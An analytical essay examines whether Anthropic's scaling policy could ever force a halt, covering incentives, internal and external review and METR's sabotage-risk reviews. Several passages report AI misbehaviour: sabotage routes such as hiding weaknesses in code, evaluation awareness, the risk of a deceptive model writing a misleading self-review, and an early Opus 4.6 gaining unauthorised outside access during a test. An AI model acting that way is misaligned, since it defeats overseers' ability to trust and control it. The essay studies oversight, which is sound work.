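Amodei would stop only if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's old policy called for a stop only if the company determined that its own protections had failed. In both cases Anthropic has to rule against itself first, and several critics think this makes a halt unlikely. Put together, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

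1. A required halt needs several findings against the company.
2. Anthropic makes all of those findings.
3. The standards leave room for judgment, so a careful person can usually defend a finding in the company's favour.
4. Anthropic pays for a halt but would suffer only part of the harm if it wrongly carried on.
5. Nobody else can reverse a finding that the safeguards are adequate.
6. Therefore a halt is unlikely, even when the danger justifies one.

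Halts should be rare at a company with good safeguards, so their rarity alone is not grounds for criticism. The conclusion is about how often Anthropic would halt when its safeguards are inadequate.

The premises depend on one another. If Anthropic had nothing to lose by stopping, it would have no reason to favor either answer when it judged itself. If the standard were a number anyone could check, even a company with a great deal to lose would have little room to interpret it in its own favor. The argument also applies better to version 2.2 of the policy than to version 3.4, which requires a halt in very few situations. When a halt is optional, the first premise matters less and the fourth matters more.

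The company can carry on when it should have stopped even if everyone involved is honest about what they believe.

### Four findings and the same two judges

Before Anthropic withdrew a model under version 2.2, it would have had to find that the model had crossed a threshold, that the safeguards fell short, that no interim measure gave equal protection, and that nothing milder than withdrawal would be enough. Requiring four findings can make a halt much less likely than requiring one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each finding has a 0.3 probability of going against the company. If the findings are independent, the chance of a halt is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.0081, which is less than one in a hundred, but it rises to 0.3 if the first adverse finding guarantees the other three.

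Anthropic was probably nearer the second case. The chief executive and the RSO made most of these decisions from overlapping evidence, and people who have just found a model dangerous are likely to examine its safeguards closely. If the first adverse finding has a probability of 0.3, and each later one has a probability of 0.8 given those before it, the chance of a halt is about 0.15. The first premise is true, but treating the findings as independent makes a halt look much less likely than it may be.

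Even accurate judges would sometimes fail to halt a model whose safeguards are inadequate. If a halt requires four independent findings and each is right nine times in ten, all four will be right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Anthropic would therefore keep selling the model about one time in three. One lenient mistake is enough to prevent a halt, but a strict mistake cannot cause one by itself.

Version 2.2 partly made up for this by putting the burden of proof on safety, which is why Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025. The first finding can therefore go against Anthropic quite easily. But the burden only helps if the judge is willing to say that a colleague's case has not met it.

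The complaint about who judges the safeguards dates from October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the first version of the policy. A critic in an online forum objected that the triggers now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer. The critic added that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models", because holding back might endanger the company.

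Another user replied that the first version had not fully specified its tests either. On this user's reading, the two executives ruled on a report in which staff had already argued the model was below the threshold, so they could reject the staff's case but not clear a model the staff thought dangerous. The critic withdrew both points and kept a narrower one. The first version had stated some triggers as test results, such as a model passing at least half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. The second version had no such line.

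That exchange shows that the second premise is too simple if it means that two people decide everything alone, because staff gather the evidence and make the first case. But those staff work for the same company, and the executives' freedom to decide is clearer under version 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays the observation that the chief executive and the RSO can decide as they like whatever the reports conclude, unless the Board and the LTBT also have to approve.

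### What the standards leave open

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. According to Karnofsky, some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights from stealing them, while others thought it didn't cover such insiders. He considered the stricter standard unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the looser one without one of the main controls it was building, a limit on how fast data can leave its computers.

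Anthropic settled the question on 14 May 2025 by changing the policy to exclude those insiders. It declared the standard met the same month. Anthropic explains in the policy's list of changes that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk.

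The explanation is reasonable, but the episode still fits the third premise because the standard could be read in a demanding way or an achievable way, and Anthropic wrote the achievable reading into the policy just before it had to comply.

The same list includes other loosened standards. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin meant to ensure that its tests gave warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, because it thought the science could not support a precise figure. It also decided that a model's ability to replicate itself would prompt further tests rather than trigger stronger protection. In July 2026, it specified that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the research threshold, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic also tightened its standards in places, adding a threshold for AI research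 in 2024 and a second threshold for weapons in 2025.

Anthropic can also use its discretion against its own interests. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous, and in November 2026 it found that it had met the research threshold. A company determined to avoid bad news could have used the same discretion to avoid both findings.

Both findings are real evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that a company judging itself will always clear itself. But neither forced a halt, because in 2025 Anthropic judged that the required protections were ready, and in 2026 the finding did not trigger an automatic stop. They do not show how Anthropic would use its discretion if an adverse finding meant shutting down its best product.

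thezvi thinks the looseness of version 3 leaves outsiders with nothing but trust, since a policy of "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". He expects Anthropic to do mostly what it believes is right. His worry is that it underestimates how hard the problems are, and a flexible standard cannot correct for that.

### Who pays for a halt, and who pays for a mistake

A second calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose a halt would mean a loss of 1 for Anthropic, and a failure of inadequate safeguards would mean a loss of 4, in fines, lost customers and damaged reputation. If *p* is the chance that the safeguards are inadequate, the company's average loss from carrying on is 4*p*. It will halt only when 4*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must be above 25 per cent. If the same failure would mean a loss of 100 for society, society would want a halt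 when 100*p* is greater than 1, so *p* need only be above 1 per cent.

If the chance is between 1 and 25 per cent, the company carries on although society would want it to stop. Suppose everyone has read the tests correctly and honestly agrees that the chance is 10 per cent. Anthropic continues because its average loss from doing so is 0.4, compared with a certain loss of 1 from stopping, while society faces an average loss of 10 if Anthropic continues.

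The calculation assumes that inadequate safeguards always lead to the failure, that a halt always prevents it, and that halting costs society no more than it costs the company. It also assumes that Anthropic ignores harm to everyone else. The results change a good deal when these assumptions do:

| Who decides, and on what assumption | Halts when the chance of inadequacy exceeds |
|---|---|
| Company that counts only its own loss | 25 per cent |
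| Company that also counts a tenth of other people's losses | About 7 per cent |
| Society, if the halt prevents all the harm | 1 per cent |
| Society, if halting costs it 5 because customers lose too | 5 per cent |
| Society, if the halt prevents only 4 per cent of the harm because rivals carry on | 25 per cent |

The last row puts numbers on Anthropic's collective action argument. If rivals would soon cause the same harm anyway, a halt by Anthropic alone achieves little, and society should be almost as reluctant as the company to order one. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for harm that only Anthropic's model could cause, such as sabotage by a model working inside the company, and weakest for abilities that several developers are about to offer.

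A halt could be very costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter. It had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic claims it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. A short halt would not bankrupt a company with that much cash, but a long one would undermine the plan on which it had sold its shares.

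On the other side of the comparison, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so other people would bear nearly all of a loss on that scale. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to anyone else. That is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but it does reflect whose losses a listed company has to count.

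#### Reasons the gap may be smaller

Caution can benefit Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei described recruits who chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Investors also did not punish the training delay. Carrying on has drawbacks for the company too. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut.

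In the calculation, such benefits lower the net cost of halting. If they lowered it from 1 to 0.4, the company would halt above 10 per cent instead of 25, a large improvement but still far from society's 1 per cent. The share price is also weak evidence about a long halt, because investors were reacting to a six-week delay.

Anthropic's leaders may also care a great deal about harm to strangers. Many of them joined the field because of it, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But even if they gave other people's losses full weight, they might not halt, because the decision also depends on their estimate of *p*. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, the user Afterimage guessed that Amodei puts the risk of disaster very low, possibly under 1 per cent, if his own company reaches superintelligence first. This is only an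 outsider's guess, but if it were right, Amodei would carry on even under society's rule in the calculation, without being selfish.

Practice would make stopping easier, but version 3 is a step back in this respect. thezvi noticed that it seems to drop the old commitment to be ready for a pause without replacing it, and he worries that Anthropic will not even consider a halt if it has not stayed able to carry one out.

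### Who could reverse the finding

The fifth premise is too strong, because Anthropic can reverse itself. It did so in August 2026, when it raised a published risk rating after finding that its classifiers had not been running for contractors. No outsider had to approve the correction or could have ordered it.

Governments can stop a company without deciding whether its safeguards met the company's own standard. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June 2026. A newsletter essay is thin sourcing for such a large claim. If the order happened as described, the fifth premise should say only that nobody outside Anthropic had a standing duty to check the finding before the company acted on it. The essay distinguishes this kind of shutdown, which an official decides to order after a model's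 release, from a pause under a rule that the company accepted beforehand.

Anthropic can also change the rule. After the rewrite, a forum critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can revise the commitment at any time. In thezvi's view, the safety levels had been useful because they constrained Anthropic, which would have had to keep its promises even when that became expensive, or admit that it had not.

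Karnofsky rejected the idea that Anthropic could change the policy at will. He had started pressing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of effort to get it adopted. A process that slow would stop Anthropic from rewriting the policy overnight to save a launch, but the company could still remove a requirement if it anticipated the problem a year ahead.

### Pressure on the people who assess risk

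The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from Karnofsky, although he was defending the company. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging, because the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that protections were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wrote, "I have felt the pressure and wish we weren't in that world."

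Williams and Freund describe the same incentive and add that the escape clause would have created another. To keep going while rivals had weak safeguards, Anthropic would have needed to argue that its own model added little risk, whether or not that was true.

Karnofsky and the critics therefore agree about much of the mechanism but disagree about the remedy. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the requirement to halt, which he thought would do no good, so that staff could report a high risk without triggering it. The critics would rather keep the requirement and stop relying on the company's judgment. thezvi endorses another critic's argument that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. He calls the failure graceful because the company noticed it.

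Without the consequence, even a frank report would not force a halt. Williams and Freund expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends deployment to cause less alarm than a pause would. With both the consequence and an outside judge, Anthropic would still want a favourable answer and would still supply most of the evidence, but it would have to persuade someone who did not share its losses from a halt.

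### The case for a rule that never causes a halt

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies in 2023, denies that a long voluntary pause was ever a main aim. He and METR wanted to make companies build protections urgently, try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree about the risks. A policy could achieve all three aims without stopping any model.

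Karnofsky's main example is the classifiers. Researchers made them a priority largely because of the scaling policy. Deploying them then took work from many teams with other things to do. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep their costs down. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless questions being blocked, decide on exemptions and get partner companies to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak without something very like the policy. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic likewise counts this "forcing function" as a past success.

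Karnofsky's account is persuasive because it explains how a promise affected behaviour inside the company. But he is an insider, and nobody can check his claim about what would have happened without the promise. The company's coordination also failed badly on the contractor platforms, and Karnofsky himself was unsure whether the result had justified the effort.

He is less positive about the policy's effect on security. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively. But it also directed attention to preventing theft of the weights, perhaps at the expense of many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

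The higher safety levels made this worse. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people read the policy as then requiring protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a halt in development, possibly for years, or an equivalent slowdown. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Neither approach produced the urgency that ASL-3 had.

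He concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner who tries to beat a personal record will finish faster than one who tries to beat the world record. The rewritten policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments and may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it.

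Whether the Roadmap can replace the threat of a halt depends on what motivated people under the old policy. Karnofsky thinks it was mostly that they knew leadership had publicly backed a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. If so, Anthropic loses little by dropping the threat. thezvi thinks the threat mattered more and expects commitments to weaken without it. Comparing how quickly Anthropic completes difficult Roadmap goals with how quickly it built ASL-3 would provide some evidence, although the goals differ.

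Karnofsky also disputes that a halt would have been right. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that stopped there would look alarmist, and some rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity. He accepts that a lone halt could be the best choice in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define those circumstances in advance well enough to be bound by them.

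A critic of how Anthropic presented its original 2023 policy took a similar view to his. The critic did not expect Anthropic to stop and wait for sufficient safeguards, and did not think so much caution would be prudent given what other developers were doing. The critic objected mainly that Anthropic's language led people to believe it would stop and wait.

This weakens the structural argument as an explanation. If Anthropic's leaders think it would usually be a mistake to halt alone, a halt is unlikely even when they measure every risk correctly. Judging its own safeguards then matters mainly because it lets the company avoid having to say publicly that its rule required a halt and that it was going ahead anyway.

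### Telling a rule that worked from one that could not bind

Defenders can point out that Anthropic may never have had to pause, because its safeguards were ready in time. By its own assessment, it had ASL-3 safeguards ready in May 2025, when it released the first model that might need them. A pause requirement can be useful even if it never causes a pause, just as a deadline can be useful even if everyone meets it.

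A year without halts gives no reason to think a rule is good rather than one that has no force, since either kind would produce such a year. If the safeguards are ready on time for every launch, staff may have planned well, or the people who judged readiness may have adjusted the standard to fit the launch date.

A delayed launch would be better evidence of whether Anthropic's own rules can hold back a release. Suppose Anthropic had published a pass mark in January, finished a model in March and failed its own test. Keeping the mark and releasing the model in June after passing would be good evidence that the rule could delay a release, while lowering the mark in April would be good evidence that it could not. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need the dates, the original standard and the failed result. Anthropic had declined to set a pass mark for ASL-3, so its success in 2025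 cannot settle whether such a rule would delay a release.

Internal drafts would also be useful evidence. The pressure Karnofsky described would look manageable if staff had once written that a safeguard was inadequate and the two executives had accepted this and given up a launch, but not if such conclusions regularly became weaker between the first draft and the last.

The delays of 2026 included a pause in general releases, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. These delays count against the fourth premise in its simplest form, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage when it judged its safeguards too weak. But no rule required the delays, so they cannot show that Anthropic would have followed one.

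The February 2026 rewrite is the closest thing to a test of this. The old policy was beginning to lead to a requirement that Anthropic believed it could not meet without a long halt, and the company removed the requirement before any model triggered it. Anthropic did this openly and gave serious reasons, and Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Still, the change suggests that the rule constrained Anthropic only while following it was easier than changing it. Karnofsky wrote at the time that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of such a policy.

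## Who inside Anthropic can challenge the judgment

The pressure Karnofsky described falls on the staff who draft risk assessments and the two executives who approve them. Other people in and around the company also read the assessments and can object. Most see a lot of information and several can criticize the assessments in writing, but very few can stop a model. Under version 3.4 of the policy, their roles are as follows.

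| Check | What it can see | Can it object on the record? | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Stress-Testing team | In its reviews so far, the unredacted reports and supporting evidence | Yes, in written reviews, one of which Anthropic has published | No |
| RSO | The draft Risk Report and all comments on it | Anthropic describes no way to record a dissent from the chief executive | Yes, by withholding approval |
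| Board | The Risk Report, colleagues' comments and the executives' decision, after approval | Yes, for example by finding that the public version omits too much | Only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| LTBT | The same documents, plus regular briefings | Yes, and it can request an external review | Only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| At least 200 employees | The final Risk Report without redactions | They can raise concerns, but they issue no formal opinion | No |
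| Noncompliance channel | Whatever the person reporting knows | Yes, anonymously or by name | No, though an investigation can lead to corrective action |

### The officer who writes, interprets and approves

The RSO has the most power on this list. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also handles reports of noncompliance, decides what unclear wording means, and oversees the policy's implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources. One person therefore helps to write the rules, interprets them and, with the chief executive, decides whether the company has met them.

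Combining these jobs has practical advantages. Someone who knows why a clause exists can apply it sensibly to a case its drafters did not foresee, and someone with influence over resources can get a weak safeguard repaired quickly. The RSO can presumably refuse to approve a Risk Report, since the decision belongs to both executives. Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and removes the RSO.

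The drawback appears when someone questions the RSO's own reading of the policy. Suppose Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports, and the RSO decides that it is not "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Anthropic then does not have to publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. An employee who disagrees can report a breach, but whether there was one depends on what "significantly" means, which the RSO also decides.

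Anthropic requires reports about the RSO's conduct to go to at least one member of the Board, so the RSO cannot be the only person to hear such a complaint. But the policy does not require the RSO to stay out of the investigation or the Board member to come from outside management. It also does not specify whether a disputed interpretation counts as "conduct", and it has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive.

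### Reporting a breach, and commenting on a draft

For other complaints, staff can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the Board promptly and may also tell the public. Because public notice is optional, staff could have used the channel even if Anthropic has announced nothing.

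In March 2026, Anthropic posted revised rules that added more channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help people who notice something odd but are not sure it breaks a rule.

The reporting channel works well for failures that can be verified. An engineer who had noticed in 2025 that a software flag was turning off the classifiers for contractors could have reported it, and an investigator could have confirmed it by checking the systems. The channel works much less well for disputes about whether safeguards are adequate, because a report has to concern possible noncompliance, and someone can approve a weak argument without breaking any rule.

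Employees who think an argument is weak have a better chance to challenge it while colleagues are commenting on the draft. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also receive those comments, so a researcher's objection can reach the trustees even if the drafters and both executives reject it, but only after the executives have decided.

Once the report is final, at least 200 employees receive it without redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information relevant to the risk was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company. Other staff with regular clearance now get a version with minimal redactions. The policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses who gets the unredacted report.

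Anthropic also expects these readers to speak up if the redactions leave an outside researcher unable to judge the report's conclusions. If a report is that heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, the company must commission an external review. Employees cannot make the finding about the redactions themselves, but the RSO, the chief executive, the Board and the LTBT can each make it alone, so an employee has to persuade only one of them.

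### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for

The LTBT gained its main powers of review in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026. It can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one, in public or in private. Anthropic must consult the Board on its choice of external reviewers, but it needs the LTBT's approval. It must also brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

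The power to request a review matters because the trustees otherwise depend on information from the company whose judgment they may want to question. Regular briefings keep them better informed, but these also come from the company. An external reviewer could tell them whether a Risk Report's argument was sound and whether it left out anything important.

The Next Web and thezvi both reported that, by mid-August, the LTBT had not requested a review of the new Risk Report. Thezvi thought it should request one next time at the latest. This is only weak evidence that the trustees are reluctant, since the report had just appeared and they had been able to request reviews for less than four months. No request has become public since. METR later reviewed the report's section on automated research, but Anthropic can arrange such a review without a request from the LTBT. The LTBT may have approved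 METR as the reviewer, in which case it would have used its new power to approve reviewers but not its new power to request a review.

A requested review would not in itself delay anything. Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and customers are already using most of the models the report covers. The LTBT can block a decision only when marginal risk plays a major role, which was presumably not the case in August, when Anthropic rated the risks as low in absolute terms.

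### How the stress-testing team reviewed the pilot report

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for mistakes in the company's safety work. The team's leader introduced its work in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* by citing the internal review that an earlier version of the policy required. Version 3.4 still requires internal feedback but does not mention the team, so Anthropic could give the job to other people without amending the policy.

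The team's best-documented review dates from 2025, when Anthropic tried out the kind of affirmative case it expected to need for more capable models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They made three main claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
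- It could not reliably cover its tracks while doing such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

They then examined nine routes to harm, such as hiding weaknesses in code or undermining safety research, and rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. They could read everything Anthropic (2025) redacted from the public version, and the company asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author said the review team had the same information as the drafters, checked their facts and analyzed many of the results itself. The team also wrote a separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 research threshold, which Anthropic showed to METR but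 did not publish with the pilot.

The team accepted the risk rating but disputed some of the framings, doubted the argument and evidence in places, and suggested improvements for later reports. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but published because they considered the subject too timely to wait for consensus.

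The drafters substantially revised their account of the threats as a result of working with the stress-testing team and with METR, which reviewed the report in parallel. This work also supported changes to training that were meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it is doing.

It was also slow. The drafters sent out their main draft on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October, more than nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report did not cover. Because Anthropic had found that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, no decision under the policy depended on the pilot, so the company did not have to work out what it would do if its own reviewers rejected the conclusion.

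The team also reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic gave METR drafts of both internal reviews (METR 2025; METR 2026), so at least one outsider could compare the company's case with its own staff's objections.

### Claude's review of the August report

For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic added a different kind of reviewer. It let an instance of Claude Mythos 5 search the company's code, documents and Slack channels for anything that the draft had got wrong, left out or redacted without good reason. Claude finished in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms:

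- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a less specific account.

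The second criticism matters because a model that has trained on a test may pass it without being safe. thezvi notes that Claude referred to another part of the same report, where Anthropic described accidentally training several models on transcripts about AI deception. Claude argued that the argument for low risk did not take enough account of this failure.

The third is harder for the public to assess. thezvi places the missing incident in the part of the report about monitoring how staff use models internally, and worries that it may be worse than the failures Anthropic did describe. Even so, readers learned from Claude's review that the incident was important, which they would not have known from a blank passage.

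Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Anthropic wrote in the report that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. In a later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the same reason without mentioning the disagreement.

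Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile if it had had more time. The public version does not include the redacted incident.

The shortage of time came partly from Anthropic's own rules, which require it to publish a Risk Report within 30 days of the last date the report covers. This report covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, the last day allowed. To spend another week on the criticisms, Anthropic would have had to miss the deadline or update the report to cover a later date. But a reviewer that needs only 24 minutes can read a draft much earlier, and then read it again after the changes.

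### A model reviewing a report on itself

Claude began its review by stating that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". Disclosing this conflict of interest helps readers but does not remove it. If Mythos 5 had hidden goals of the kind the report was meant to rule out, a reassuring review would serve those goals. Even without hidden goals, the model might share Anthropic's assumptions because Anthropic trained it.

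Relying on Claude's review is also circular. The first of the report's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Trusting the review depends on much the same claim, since a model that could deceive its developers could also write a misleading review.

Claude's criticisms are more useful than its praise because they are easier to check. Staff can check whether a data filter failed or an evaluation leaked, whoever pointed it out, but they would have to repeat the review to check praise such as "candid and largely faithful". A deceptive model might include a few true criticisms to seem honest, but those would still help the people correcting the report.

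A model does have advantages as a reviewer. It can search far more messages and code than a person could in the same time, and it does not risk its pay by criticising a manager's work. Using another developer's model would avoid part of the conflict, but Anthropic would have to give a competitor's system access to its confidential files. A simpler improvement would be for the stress-testing team to check a sample of Claude's searches, including some that found nothing wrong.

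### Where more review would not help

Internal reviewers have found weak reasoning and important omissions, and some of their findings changed what Anthropic did. But internal review has not always led Anthropic to fix an argument before publishing it. The February report included a survey so poorly designed that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Either colleagues had missed the problems or the drafters had not acted on their comments.

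Reviewers can also miss the same things as the drafters. In February, Anthropic had not thought of the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could occur. A reviewer could have checked every sentence of the draft against its evidence, found each one accurate, and still missed the gap. To find it, the reviewer would have had to ask which systems the report left out and test whether the classifiers were running on them.

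The dispute over "low" and "very low" was different. The senior staff who disagreed in August presumably had much the same evidence, and Anthropic doesn't define either phrase numerically, which could have settled the matter. The pilot's drafters had a similar problem in 2025, when they wrote that they did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. Another internal review might have explained the disagreement better, but the chief executive and the RSO would still have chosen the rating.

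## What outside reviewers may see, say and stop

By November 2026, the nonprofit METR had published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, and six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. They read material the public never sees, and Anthropic does not pay them. But under Anthropic's scaling policy, outside reviewers, including METR, can only comment on decisions.

### When a review is compulsory

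Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the LTBT asks for one, in public or in private. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research, and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Unless the LTBT asks for a review, Anthropic could therefore publish a nearly complete report on a model above the threshold, or a heavily redacted one on a model just below it, without any outside check.

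On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold because of models it expects to build, but the rule on compulsory review covers models that have already crossed it. Read literally, that rule would still not require a reviewer for a report on today's models. But Anthropic's plans for this threshold include Risk Reports on its security and alignment work, "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party. If those plans apply, the next report, due by mid-February 2027, needs a reviewer no matter how few redactions it has.

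For all other reports, Anthropic promises only to "work toward a practice" of outside review. It calls the whole arrangement an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work.

A reviewer must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model only pretends during training to have the values its developers want. It must also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This rule is lenient, since a firm that earned most of its income from AI developers could still pass. The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. The organisation, the people doing the review and the managers above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and managers also may not have a relative, partner or housemate who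 works there, though they may have friends there.

The reviewer receives the whole report except what Anthropic needs to cut to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. Each assesses whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning is strong, explains any disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any are relevant to their disagreements. They must keep confidential information to themselves but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

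The external review may come after the decision. The chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, then send it to the Board and the LTBT. Anthropic gives it to the external reviewers within a week of that step and asks for their public comments within 30 days. On this schedule, a review could appear about five weeks after the two executives approve the report.

Anthropic is trying to have reviews finished before the Board and the LTBT consider a report, and may later require this. Earlier reviews would matter most when marginal risk plays a major role, because those two bodies then have a binding vote. In ordinary cases, they would be better informed about a decision the executives had already made.

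### The yearly check of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance, which covers only procedure. For the August 2026 Risk Report, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published it within 30 days of the last date it covered, that both executives approved it, and that at least 200 employees received the full text. Anthropic could have done all of this even if the report's "low" rating for misalignment was wrong. The check is still worth having, because these steps put the report in front of people who might object.

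The yearly check would be less useful for finding a missing external review. A report counts as significantly redacted only if the RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the LTBT judges that it is. If none of them does, Anthropic breaks no procedure by not commissioning a review. Anthropic also does not promise to publish the check's results.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received drafts with and without the redactions, so it could see what the public would not. The review mattered for more than these two models because Anthropic meant the report's argument to cover future models within a stated range.

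Bowman and colleagues revised their account of the threats partly in response to METR's comments, then released METR's review together with their own report. This is the clearest case of an outside reviewer changing Anthropic's argument before the public read it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers Opus 4.6. METR had Anthropic's full report, including five passages cut from the public version, along with a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It found the evidence mostly clearly presented but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

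METR disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, the tests in which Anthropic looks for signs that a model is deceptive or has harmful aims. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. METR thought this might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper work on evaluation awareness and on whether models can disguise bad intentions in their written reasoning.

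In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR's criticism may have contributed to this caveat, but researchers already knew about the problem, and Anthropic might have included the caveat anyway.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That reassurance later looked weaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in January. This happened during a test, not in public use, and the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. The incident therefore does not contradict METR's statement and is not clear evidence of bad intentions.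 But nobody knew about it in March, and how much reassurance a record without incidents provides depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

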